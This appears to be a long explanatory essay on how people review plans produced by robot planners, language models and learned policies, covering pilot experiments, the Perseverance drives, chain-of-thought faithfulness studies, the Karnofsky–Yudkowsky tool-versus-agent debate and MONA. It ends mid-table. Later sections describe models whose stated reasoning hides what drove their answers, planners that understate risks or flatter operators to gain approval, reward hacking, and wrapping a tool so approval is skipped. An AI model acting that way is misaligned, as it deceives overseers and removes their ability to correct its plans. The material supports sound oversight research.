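In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots decided to fly north of the storms. The computer's route turned back towards the destination close to the forecast edge of the storm. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route chose this one, as did nine of the ten who received it automatically. Only two of the pilots who drew their own routes chose the same path, and six stayed farther from the storm.

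Pilots who drew their own routes also considered more possibilities. Four of them worked out routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. Pilots who had to request a suggestion behaved much like those who received one automatically, so the difference does not depend on the computer offering suggestions unprompted.

Layton and colleagues call over-reliance a shallow explanation for this result. They looked instead at what each version of the software made pilots do. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose one leg at a time. At the point where the route could turn back, they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

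Designers can act on this explanation by changing what the interface shows. It could zoom in on the leg nearest the storm and show how far the forecast might be off. A warning not to trust the computer too much would leave the operator looking at the same national map.

All the routes in this case were reasonable, so the pilots who accepted the computer's suggestion made no mistake, but the same habit could lead them to accept a bad route. In another case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software proposed a route between two severe storms that might have grown together. It treated weather forecasts as certain, so its calculations did not mark the route as risky. To see the problem, a pilot would have to consider the forecast's uncertainty, which most pilots given a ready-made route had not done in the first case.

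Working without suggestions had drawbacks too. In the second case, strong headwinds blew south of the storm and tailwinds blew north of it. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in this group had not checked the winds on the map. All but one of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions went north.

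As a compromise, operators could sketch a rough route before seeing the computer's. They would already have looked closely at the difficult part, and they could still use the more efficient route. Layton and colleagues did not test this order, and sketching would take time that an operator in charge of several robots may not have.

### Which features helped

The evidence for showing operators predicted outcomes is mixed. Bhaskara describes a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues in which some participants saw a graph of how each choice would affect total resource use. In one version of the task, they used more fuel than participants who saw only the reasons for a route. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that accompanied soldiers, seeing predicted outcomes improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasons and of what would happen next.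 Neither experiment required participants to reject a bad plan.

Barnes and colleagues also report preliminary results from Wang and colleagues, whose simulated robot explained its decisions in text. People who understood the basis for a decision were less likely to follow the robot when it was wrong, and more willing to rely on a low-ability robot when it was right. The two larger sets of experiments also found that giving reasons helped.

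| Feature | Effect on rejection of bad plans | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the plan | Higher in Mercado and colleagues' study and in Wright and colleagues' first experiment | No clear benefit when the map already showed both routes |
| Stated doubts and assumptions | Higher in Mercado and colleagues' study, with some support from the follow-up | The planner can state only what its model contains |
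| Predicted outcomes | Unclear | One experiment found worse route choices |
| Independent information | Much higher for people who saw no reasons | Far more good suggestions rejected |
| Alternatives | Not tested separately | Pilots who drew their own routes compared more options but sometimes chose inefficient ones |
| Age of information, without guidance | Lower than with reasons alone | Trust was higher |

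Showing the age of the information came closest to raising only confidence. But higher trust can also accompany better decisions. In the study by Mercado and colleagues, trust and correct rejections rose together because the interface made people better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones.

### From the laboratory to real operations

Faults were far more common in these experiments than any team would tolerate in a working planner. Mercado and colleagues made 37.5 per cent of the recommendations wrong, and Wright and colleagues made a third wrong. Participants therefore soon had reason to be suspicious. An operator who has approved months of good plans has no such reason, and so will probably reject a smaller share of bad plans than the participants did.

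Other differences work in the opposite direction. The participants in the convoy experiments came mainly from a university, were about 21 years old on average, and had about an hour and a half of training. Professional operators know their robots much better and have more to lose if a plan fails. The convoy simulation also paused while participants decided, so it did not test decisions made while the vehicles were moving.

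The flight-planning study came closer to real work, with professional pilots and, in at least one case, real weather data. But the pilots had no passengers, air traffic controllers or colleagues to deal with, and only ten people used each version. The study is better evidence of how a suggestion changes a pilot's search than of how often pilots would accept a dangerous route.

In the convoy experiments, a careful person could also always find the planted error, because each wrong suggestion conflicted with a message on the participant's screen. Real faults may not conflict with anything on the screen. Nothing on the rover operator's screen conflicts with the misplaced panorama, so even the 81 per cent rate from the best interfaces can't be used to estimate the chance of catching that fault.

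## Plans written by language models and learned policies

Most of the planners described so far search a planning model that people wrote, so software can check a plan against the model's rules. More and more robots instead get their plans from a trained network, whose numerical weights nobody can read as rules. The network may be a language model, which writes a plan as text or code, or a learned policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

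A language model might have avoided the mistake in the rover's plan, because it can use a note such as "the scientists want a picture of the first site", which a conventional planner can't. But the operator loses some ability to question the plan. If the operator asks why the panorama comes after the drive, the language model generates an answer the same way it generated the plan, and the answer may have little to do with how the order came about. The operator can still ask for a contrastive explanation, such as a second plan with the panorama first. But if the model replies that no such plan exists, that reply isn't based on a search that ruled one out. Software also can't compute a conflict set unless someone supplies explicit constraints.

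### Robots with no plan to read

Some large robot models produce motor commands directly, so the operator has no task plan to review. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) applied 149 criteria for industrial use to 324 such models that can handle objects, and even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria.

Many of the models that produce motor commands are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take in camera images and a written instruction. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current systems. RT-2 and OpenVLA encode movements as tokens, the units in which language models write text, while π0 generates continuous movements. Some VLAs produce several movements at once before processing new images. An operator could preview those few movements in a simulator, but the rest of the task has no plan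 yet.

A model's output can be easier for operators to read without making the robot perform worse. Qin and colleagues describe a test in which the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot in 20 tasks. When the model gave only a target position and a conventional controller filled in the movement, 58.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 40.0 per cent when the model generated all eight steps of the movement itself. A single target is also far easier for an operator to check than a series of small movements.

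### Written subtasks

Some systems write their next steps in words before the robot moves. In Hi Robot, one model gives short language commands to a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the user can step in to change them.

An operator's review of a written plan is useful only if the robot's movements follow the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot model that lists all the steps of a task, the steps it has finished and the step it will do next. On tasks like those in its smallest training set, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the text correctly named a can of soup as the next object to pick up, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

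To make a robot's movements match its written plan, Wu and colleagues generate ten possible movement sequences for each written step and simulate their outcomes. A separate vision-language model judges whether each outcome matches the text, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. The method succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks. With a new background and camera angle, the success rate fell to 45 per cent, though the method still did better than the others tested.

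All these tests took place in simulation, so the software could predict outcomes with copies of the robot's environment. A real robot would need a digital twin or a learned model of the world, which would be less accurate. The judging model receives only the first image of the task and the predicted last image, so it could miss a near collision between them.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) proposes a test of whether a plan influences the robot's movements. Its planner produces waypoints, each specifying a posture for the robot, the gripper settings and the number of small actions allowed to reach that waypoint. The test alters a waypoint and measures how much the robot's actions change, then compares this with how much they vary by chance when the waypoint stays the same. If the two amounts are similar, the plan the operator is reviewing has almost no effect on the robot.

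### Generated code and formal checks

A program can constrain the robot more than a sentence can, provided that the computer runs the program directly. SHRIMP's language model, for example, had to build its plans from a fixed set of actions, so software could check them and repair some of their faults. In other systems, the program only guides a learned policy. AW-0, which Qin and colleagues describe, writes a short program for each subtask, and a network uses the program to help generate the next movements. One program for flattening a blanket has the left gripper take a new hold while the right keeps its grip, and then has both arms pull the blanket taut. The operator can read the program, but the robot's movements may still differ from it, as they can with written subtasks.

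Software can also check a candidate plan against explicit rules before an operator sees it. The survey gives several examples:

- SayPlan uses a simulator of a building's rooms and objects to find steps that would fail, and the language model then revises the plan.
- MaCoPlanner converts industrial manuals into structured rules and checks the proposed actions against them.
- EmboTeam uses a language model to interpret the request but leaves the search to a conventional planner. It then converts the plan into a behaviour tree, a structure that includes conditions and fallback actions.

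EmboTeam restores much of what the operator lost, because the conventional planner again works from explicit actions and goals that software can query. But the language model may misinterpret the request, and the planner would then find a valid plan for the wrong goal. The operator therefore needs to review the translated goal as well as the plan. None of these checks would detect a missing requirement, such as where the rover should take its panorama.

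*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applies a similar check to a model's reasoning. The software scores how well the image supports each step and rewrites any step that scores below a threshold. This could stop a model from reasoning about a cup that is not on the table, but it would not show whether the remaining steps led to the model's decision.

### Predicted images and video

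A network can also show the operator the outcome it predicts. UniPi and RoboDreamer, two systems in the survey, generate a video of the task and then infer which actions would produce it. CoT-VLA predicts a single image of the intended result. ReflectVLM predicts images for a proposed series of actions and uses them to choose the next action.

Operators could watch such a video much as they would a simulated preview, but they should trust it less. A physics simulator calculates how objects move from their weights and contacts, whereas a video network generates images that resemble its training data. The video may show something the robot cannot do, or the software may fail to find actions that match it. A model trained to predict video may also skip that step when it controls a robot, as Fast-WAM does, leaving the operator with nothing to watch.

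### The Perseverance drives

The two drives that Claude planned for the Perseverance rover in December 2025 are an example of generated plans that went through a full review. The rover's human drivers normally study images and terrain data and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's navigation software steers around obstacles between waypoints. A bad route can end a mission, as when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

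Engineers at JPL first gave Claude years of data and experience from driving the rover. According to NASA, the model then analysed high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

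JPL then ran the commands through the simulation it uses every day for Perseverance. The simulation modelled more than 500,000 variables to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, project the rover's positions and predict hazards along the route.

The rover drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's ground-level cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the images Claude had used, so the drivers divided that part more finely. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

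NASA writes that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, while Anthropic writes that Claude had not seen the ground-level images. Anthropic's account fits NASA's own details better, because the only data NASA lists for Claude's analysis are the orbital images and the slope data. It is also less flattering to Anthropic, which made the model. But Anthropic's account is the only source for the change to the route, and neither account lists all the changes.

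This review was effective partly because the plan was in a format the team already used, so the drivers could read it and their existing tools could process it. It also helped that the simulator was independent of Claude and calculated what the commands would do, so a persuasive but mistaken description of the route could not affect the result. Claude's criticism of its own work was a weaker check, since the same model might overlook the same hazard twice.

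The drivers also had information that the model lacked. According to Anthropic, the ground-level images led to the change. A reviewer with only the orbital images might have had no reason to make it. Finally, the rover could wait safely while people studied the route. The JPL engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time. That saving will be worthwhile only if the drivers still have time to compare each route with the ground-level images.

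The drivers could judge this route because they had planned such routes by hand for years. Operators may not be able to judge the plans of a system that plans better than they do. Two successful drives also cannot show how often a review like this would catch a dangerous route.

### A swarm that turns rejections into constraints

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for people with much less time. The operator describes a mission by voice or by marking an image, and a language model divides the work among the drones and writes the code to control them. The operator can then read a short summary of the plan, as well as the model's reasoning and the code, and must confirm the plan before anything runs.

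If the operator rejects a plan, the system treats the correction as a high-priority constraint and plans again. After a weather alert, for example, the operator might tell the system to avoid the north-west part of the area. This is much easier than translating an objection into a planner's formal terms. But the operator needs to check that the new plan complies, because a language model has to interpret and follow the correction, whereas MAPGEN's planner enforced its constraints.

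Ten drone operators tested the system in simulation, on ten disaster sites each. One drone mapped the obstacles, another searched for survivors at low altitude, and a third relayed communications. A collision, a lost link or entry into a zone of strong wind made the whole mission fail. The operators did every mission in four ways, 400 missions in all:

| Who made the plan | Successful missions | Survivors found | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
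|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, writing code by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Language model without the system's knowledge base and worked examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system, running its first plan without review | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system with operator review | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

Review raised the success rate by 32 percentage points and added 76 seconds to the average mission. The true increase in time may be smaller, because failed missions ended early, which lowered the average for unreviewed plans. Operators also reported a lower workload when they reviewed the plans, perhaps because it is frustrating to watch a mission fail without being able to prevent it.

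Review was so valuable here partly because bad plans were common. In the earlier example of 200 plans, 5 per cent were bad, and 7 of the reviewer's 26 rejections were correct. If 38 per cent had been bad, about four in five of the same reviewer's rejections would have been correct.

Some of the benefit of review came from the operators' extra information rather than from spotting faults in the plan. Without review, drones flew into wind zones in 19 per cent of missions. These zones appeared at random places after the first minute, so the first plan could not have accounted for them. An operator with a weather alert could warn the system, much as the rover drivers could use their ground-level images.

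The results do not separate the effects of the summary, the reasoning and the code. All three come from the same language model, and only the code controls the drones. If the summary leaves out a mistake in the code, an operator who reads only the summary will approve the faulty code. Ji and colleagues write that running the approved code exactly as written removes the risk of errors from the language model, but it only prevents changes after approval. An error the operator overlooks will still reach the drones, and 6 per cent of the reviewed missions failed.

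### Keeping the planner's account from the reviewer

A second model could do some of the reviewing, but the planner's description of its own work might sway it. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowBody, a harness, which is software that connects a general-purpose AI model to a robot's cameras and controls. The model plans the robot's actions. In a separate request, the same model or another one checks important results without seeing the planner's description.

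The harness requests a review when the robot grasps or releases something, stops making progress, or reaches what the planner considers a milestone or the end of the task. The reviewing model receives fixed criteria, the relevant images, the movements the robot actually made and any unresolved evidence against success, but not the planner's account of how well things went. If the evidence is inconclusive, the robot has to look again or try to recover before the task can count as complete.

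This arrangement checks results rather than plans, so it can't prevent a bad action. Other software checks each movement in advance for problems such as a joint going past its limit. The two roles may also share a model and its blind spots. Lou and colleagues therefore require separate measurements, rather than the reviewing model's approval, for lasting changes to the system's stored information about the robot's body.

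With the KnowBody harness, a robot arm completed 12 of 16 attempts at tasks such as writing a digit and pouring water, compared with 4 of 16 when the same AI model used a standard harness. KnowBody added both a separate reviewer and information about the arm's geometry and movement, so the experiment does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

AI reviewers warrant caution. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. Although the jury saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a correct reference answer, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three models accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened as described.

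When the researchers made the instructions stricter, the jury labelled almost no analysis correct. Like the operators who saw hazards on both routes, it mainly objected more often. The jury was not a reliable reviewer even with access to the right answer, but the experiment does not show whether the written reasoning made it lenient.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The swarm's operators could read the language model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of what produced the answer.

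Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An operator who sees only the final explanation could miss most of these acknowledgements. The exact figures are uncertain because different methods of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

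Robot planners get much of their information from maps, sensors and databases, and influences from these sources may be harder to trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in identical words returned by a software tool. When the answers followed the preference, every model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so less often if the information came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close this gap.

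Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help much. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning that changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence of extreme insertions in only 5.1 per cent of cases, and of more plausible ones in 35.3 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted text. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely.

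However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A hint can sway a model without the model writing anything down, but the model may have to work through a long schedule step by step. Its written calculation of battery use may therefore be more trustworthy than its stated reason for choosing one route.

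In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that output a description of the scene, a reason for a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre itself and then a path. An AI judge checked whether these parts agreed with one another and with the camera image. Before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, all of them agreed in 27.7 per cent of outputs. Rewarding accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 61.4 per cent, but the path error was about 4 per cent larger than with the accuracy reward alone.

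In one test, the researchers edited a cyclist into the road. The model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but its path had the vehicle speeding up. Software can catch such contradictions by comparing the text with the path. But agreement between them does not prove that the stated reasons led to the path, because a model can choose a path first and then write a justification to match.

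### Relying on stated reasons

In the experiments where displayed reasons helped operators reject bad plans, the researchers had designed both the recommendations and the reasons. A language model's stated reasons may not match the actual basis of its plan, so displaying them may not help operators reject its bad plans.

Even unfaithful reasoning can help an operator find a mistake. If the text assumes that a blocked road is open, the operator should question the plan whether or not that assumption led to it. But reasoning without visible mistakes is only weak evidence for a plan, because it may leave out whatever mattered most. It is safest to treat the text as a list of claims to check against the commands, the simulation and other information. The operator should also see the original reasoning if possible, since Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out places where the reasoning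 was uncertain or changed direction.

Operators can also directly test the reason a model gives for its plan. Foutter and colleagues point out that if a driving model changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. Suppose a language model puts the rover's panorama last and gives better light after noon as the reason. The operator could add to the request that the light will be equally good all day and generate a new plan. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the operator should run both versions of the request several times. If the panorama comes last about as often in each, the light probably did not determine the order.

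## Plans that the operator cannot judge

The rover drivers had the experience to judge Claude's routes, but operators would lack the experience to judge the plans of a planner that was better than any person. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether showing people such a planner's plans would make it safe. Karnofsky was then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could handle any kind of intellectual problem, but most of their arguments also apply to robot planners.

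### A tool that only reports

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints his argument, distinguishes two kinds of AI. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity *P*. An "agent" then carries out the action, while a "tool" gives a user-friendly summary of the action, its likely effects and the alternatives that also score well. Karnofsky modelled the tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because neither of its steps instructs it to maximise *P*.

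Karnofsky had already written the design as pseudocode in an email to the programmer Jaan Tallinn, which appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). In simplified form:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    remember the action if its score is the highest so far
report(best action)
```

The last line calls an interface that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions. The user can then add constraints and ask again, much as the operator of a robot planner does. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to do anything that existing people and computers could not.

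Karnofsky thought the tool could do harm, since it would help a greedy user as readily as a kind one. Tallinn added that someone could easily write a "master" program that queried the tool repeatedly and carried out its answers. On a robot, the equivalent would be removing the approval gate, which may take only a few lines of code.

### The difficulty of reporting

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that reporting a plan to people is itself an unsolved problem. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AGI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have to trust the plan because they could not verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

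Much less capable robot planners already cause this difficulty. MAPGEN's operators could read every line of its automatic plans and still struggled to explain them. Yudkowsky also noted that a real planner can't try every possible action, as the pseudocode does, and has to take shortcuts. The details of its plan therefore depend partly on what is easy for the algorithm to produce. The ordering decisions in rover plans are a small example, because even a perfect report could give no better reason for them than convenience.

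The software also has to select which effects to report. In the comments below the reply, Yudkowsky imagines two ways to rescue a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If an AI has no information that people value music, its report might omit that loss, and a list of every effect would be too long to read. The rover's timetable has the same fault because it lists no sites, so this objection applies to quite simple planners too.

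A designer might respond by making understandable plans part of the system's goal. Yudkowsky warns that the system could then achieve the goal by shaping what its users believe. In an example adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

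Changing a robot planner's goal can replace one problem with another. A planner rewarded for accurate time estimates could schedule long idle periods so that every job finishes on time. If the designer rewards mission results instead, the planner could understate a risk to keep the operator from rejecting a plan. A conventional planner such as EUROPA cannot do this deliberately, because it has no model of the operator's beliefs. This concern applies much more to systems that learn how to present their plans.

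### Software that never asks

Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool because most existing software did. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that involve them in decisions and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval. Factory robots carry out movements themselves instead of suggesting them to people, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most of these cases, the drawbacks of human advice would outweigh its benefits.

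A system administrator made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator would first write a program that answered a question, and give it the power to act once its answers were reliable.

Perseverance's scheduler partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since it revises the timetable without human approval. But the rover's team still approves the goals and limits, so automation moved the review to an earlier stage. In the simulated rescue missions with drones, consulting the operator was clearly worth the extra time. As planners improve, though, each review catches fewer faults, which may lead a company to drop reviews even if the remaining faults are severe.

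Karnofsky considered a related objection, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This does not cover the more ordinary case of a careful company that removes an approval step because it is slow and rarely changes anything.

### What Karnofsky conceded

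In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a way to develop a tool safely. The program would compute a plan, and fixed procedures with no goals of their own would print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. Developers would adjust the program until its plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had proved reliable.

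Karnofsky conceded that computers can model the world in ways people don't recognise, and that interfaces that reveal a model's assumptions and predictions may be difficult to build. But he said software developers had repeatedly built them. For example, the map in Google Maps lets people see where a route goes and why it might suit them, even though nobody could understand the raw calculations.

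Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was far too simple a comparison. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, combined 107 algorithms, and he said it would be much harder to find out why it made a recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for this, but also found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach from normal software. Neither gave evidence of what the Netflix developers could see.

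Experience with robot planners partly supports each side. Crosscheck's users could usually follow its explanations, so good interfaces are possible. But Perseverance's scheduler follows a simple procedure, which makes its failures unusually easy to explain. A more powerful search would produce better timetables, though the explanations would be longer.

### Hard to find and hard to check

Some plans are hard to find but easy to check. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to develop an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. But anyone can check a given solution by making the moves. Similarly, a planner may need a long search to fit dozens of activities into a rover's day. But a simple program can then check the timetable against each rule, even if the planner is more intelligent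 than the person running the check.

Other plans are hard both to find and to check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. A rover planner might likewise tell the team to abandon a promising rock and drive for three months to a plain, because of a pattern in orbital images that no scientist can see. The team could check that each drive was safe but could not judge whether the plain was worth the journey.

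| Plan | What people can check in advance | What they cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| A short solution to a Rubik's Cube | Whether it solves the cube | Whether it is the shortest solution |
| A full day's timetable for a rover | Whether it meets every written rule | Whether the rules include everything the scientists want |
| Move 37 | Whether the move is legal | Whether it helps to win |
| A three-month drive to an unpromising plain | Whether the route avoids known hazards | Whether the destination is worth the time |

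As the table shows, a plan can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another.

### Plans selected for approval

When people can't check whether a plan is good, it matters how the planner selects it. A planner that selects for outcome returns the plan with the best predicted result. One that selects for approval returns the plan the operator is most likely to accept. A planner can also combine the two, by counting a plan's result only if the operator lets it go ahead. Suppose it has three plans to choose from:

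| Plan | Value if carried out | Chance of approval | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and familiar | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Excellent but strange | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Poor but attractively described | 20 | 99% | 19.8 |

Selecting for outcome picks the strange plan, selecting for approval picks the poor one, and the combined rule picks the familiar one. However, the combined rule also rewards persuasive descriptions. If a more flattering description raised the strange plan's chance of approval to 95 per cent, its score would rise from 40 to 95. This does no harm if the plan is excellent, but if the planner has overestimated its value, the same description makes the operator more likely to approve a bad plan.

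Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argues that a very capable tool would propose only plans that people would not want to stop, at least until it was too late. People would stop a plan once it began to look harmful, and the plan would then not achieve its goal. Commenters objected that this assumes the tool takes people's reactions into account. A tool could instead list the plans that would score best if someone carried them out, without considering what happens when it shows the list.

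The commenters' version describes conventional robot planners well, but not a language model trained on operators' verdicts, because that training rewards whatever makes people accept a plan, including a misleading description. A milder form of this selection can occur without such training. In Karnofsky's procedure, developers adjust the program until its plan looks safe, and an adjustment can achieve this by making the fault harder to see. The risk is small with a few careful adjustments and much larger with thousands of automatic ones.

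### A second AI as critic

If an operator can't find the faults in a plan, another AI might point them out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic outside their expertise. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main test, they then read a debate between two copies of an AI model, each defending one of the statements.

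The debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). Hearing an opposing case seems to help people more than hearing one case at length. But even after the debate, 42.4 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

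Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent by combining the answers of grouped participants and giving more weight to confident ones. Group discussion after the debate brought no further gain. A team could copy this by having several operators judge a plan separately before comparing verdicts, though this would take more staff time.

AI models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop was not statistically significant. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after a debate than human judges, at 78.5 against 70.1 per cent. Whether a team can let an AI make the final judgement seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

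In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to plan review, in which people knew that the AI was usually right. They gave 192 participants questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and let them question an AI whose answers were 75 per cent correct. The participants got only 71 per cent right, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Reading arguments for both sides first did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the AI was wrong. Those cases matter most when a robot could do serious damage. In a second study, searching online made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

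*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in text and computer code, but also described problems that did not exist. It also cites research finding that larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. In tests of several oversight methods, including debate, success rates fell as the system under review grew stronger.

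A second critic may also add less than the first. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They found that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism as each other 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. A robot team would probably gain more by pairing an AI critic with a person than by adding more AI critics.

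Reading the critic's doubts about a plan first may also influence the operator's judgement. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper based on the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four towards the same view. Operators could guard against this by writing down their own doubts before reading the critic's.

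None of these studies used robot plans. A critic can run a proposed movement in a simulator, and the result is better evidence than an argument about law or history. But in a debate about the three-month drive, both sides would rely on predictions about the plain that the operator could not check.

### Smaller choices and formal proofs

A team can also limit the robot to plans that people or software can check. For example, it might keep the robot inside a fenced area, cap its speed and forbid actions the robot cannot undo. Farquhar and colleagues consider such limits sensible but say they work best in well-understood settings, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to achieve a result. A warehouse meets these conditions much better than a disaster site does.

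The limits also rule out some excellent plans. A Go program restricted to moves that experts understood could not have played AlphaGo's Move 37. For most robots this loss seems minor, since a slightly slower delivery does little harm, but it gives companies a reason to loosen the limits as they come to trust the planner.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a plan or program has a stated property, such as never moving an arm into a certain area. It suits plans that are hard to find but easy to check, because software can check a proof however clever the planner is. Yudkowsky stresses in his reply that most of the work is in choosing the right property to prove. For example, a proof would have shown that the rover's original plan met every written rule.

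A proof also depends on its assumptions about the physical world. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply lists ways encryption can fail after experts have proved it secure. For instance, the proof may assume perfect random numbers or ignore that an attacker can time the computer's calculations. A proof about a robot arm could likewise fail because of a worn joint or an obstacle missing from the map.

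### Rewarding steps before their results

MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") is a reinforcement learning method that changes how an AI learns to plan. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, because people may see nothing wrong with any single step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a* in each state *s* that maximises:

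immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards

An early action can therefore earn credit for a later success, however strange the connection between them. MONA removes the future rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) + approval *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The overseer approves each action based on how useful it seems for the future, before seeing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose purpose the overseer can see. The overseer doesn't need to be able to produce the whole plan, because judging a step is usually easier than inventing one.

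Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
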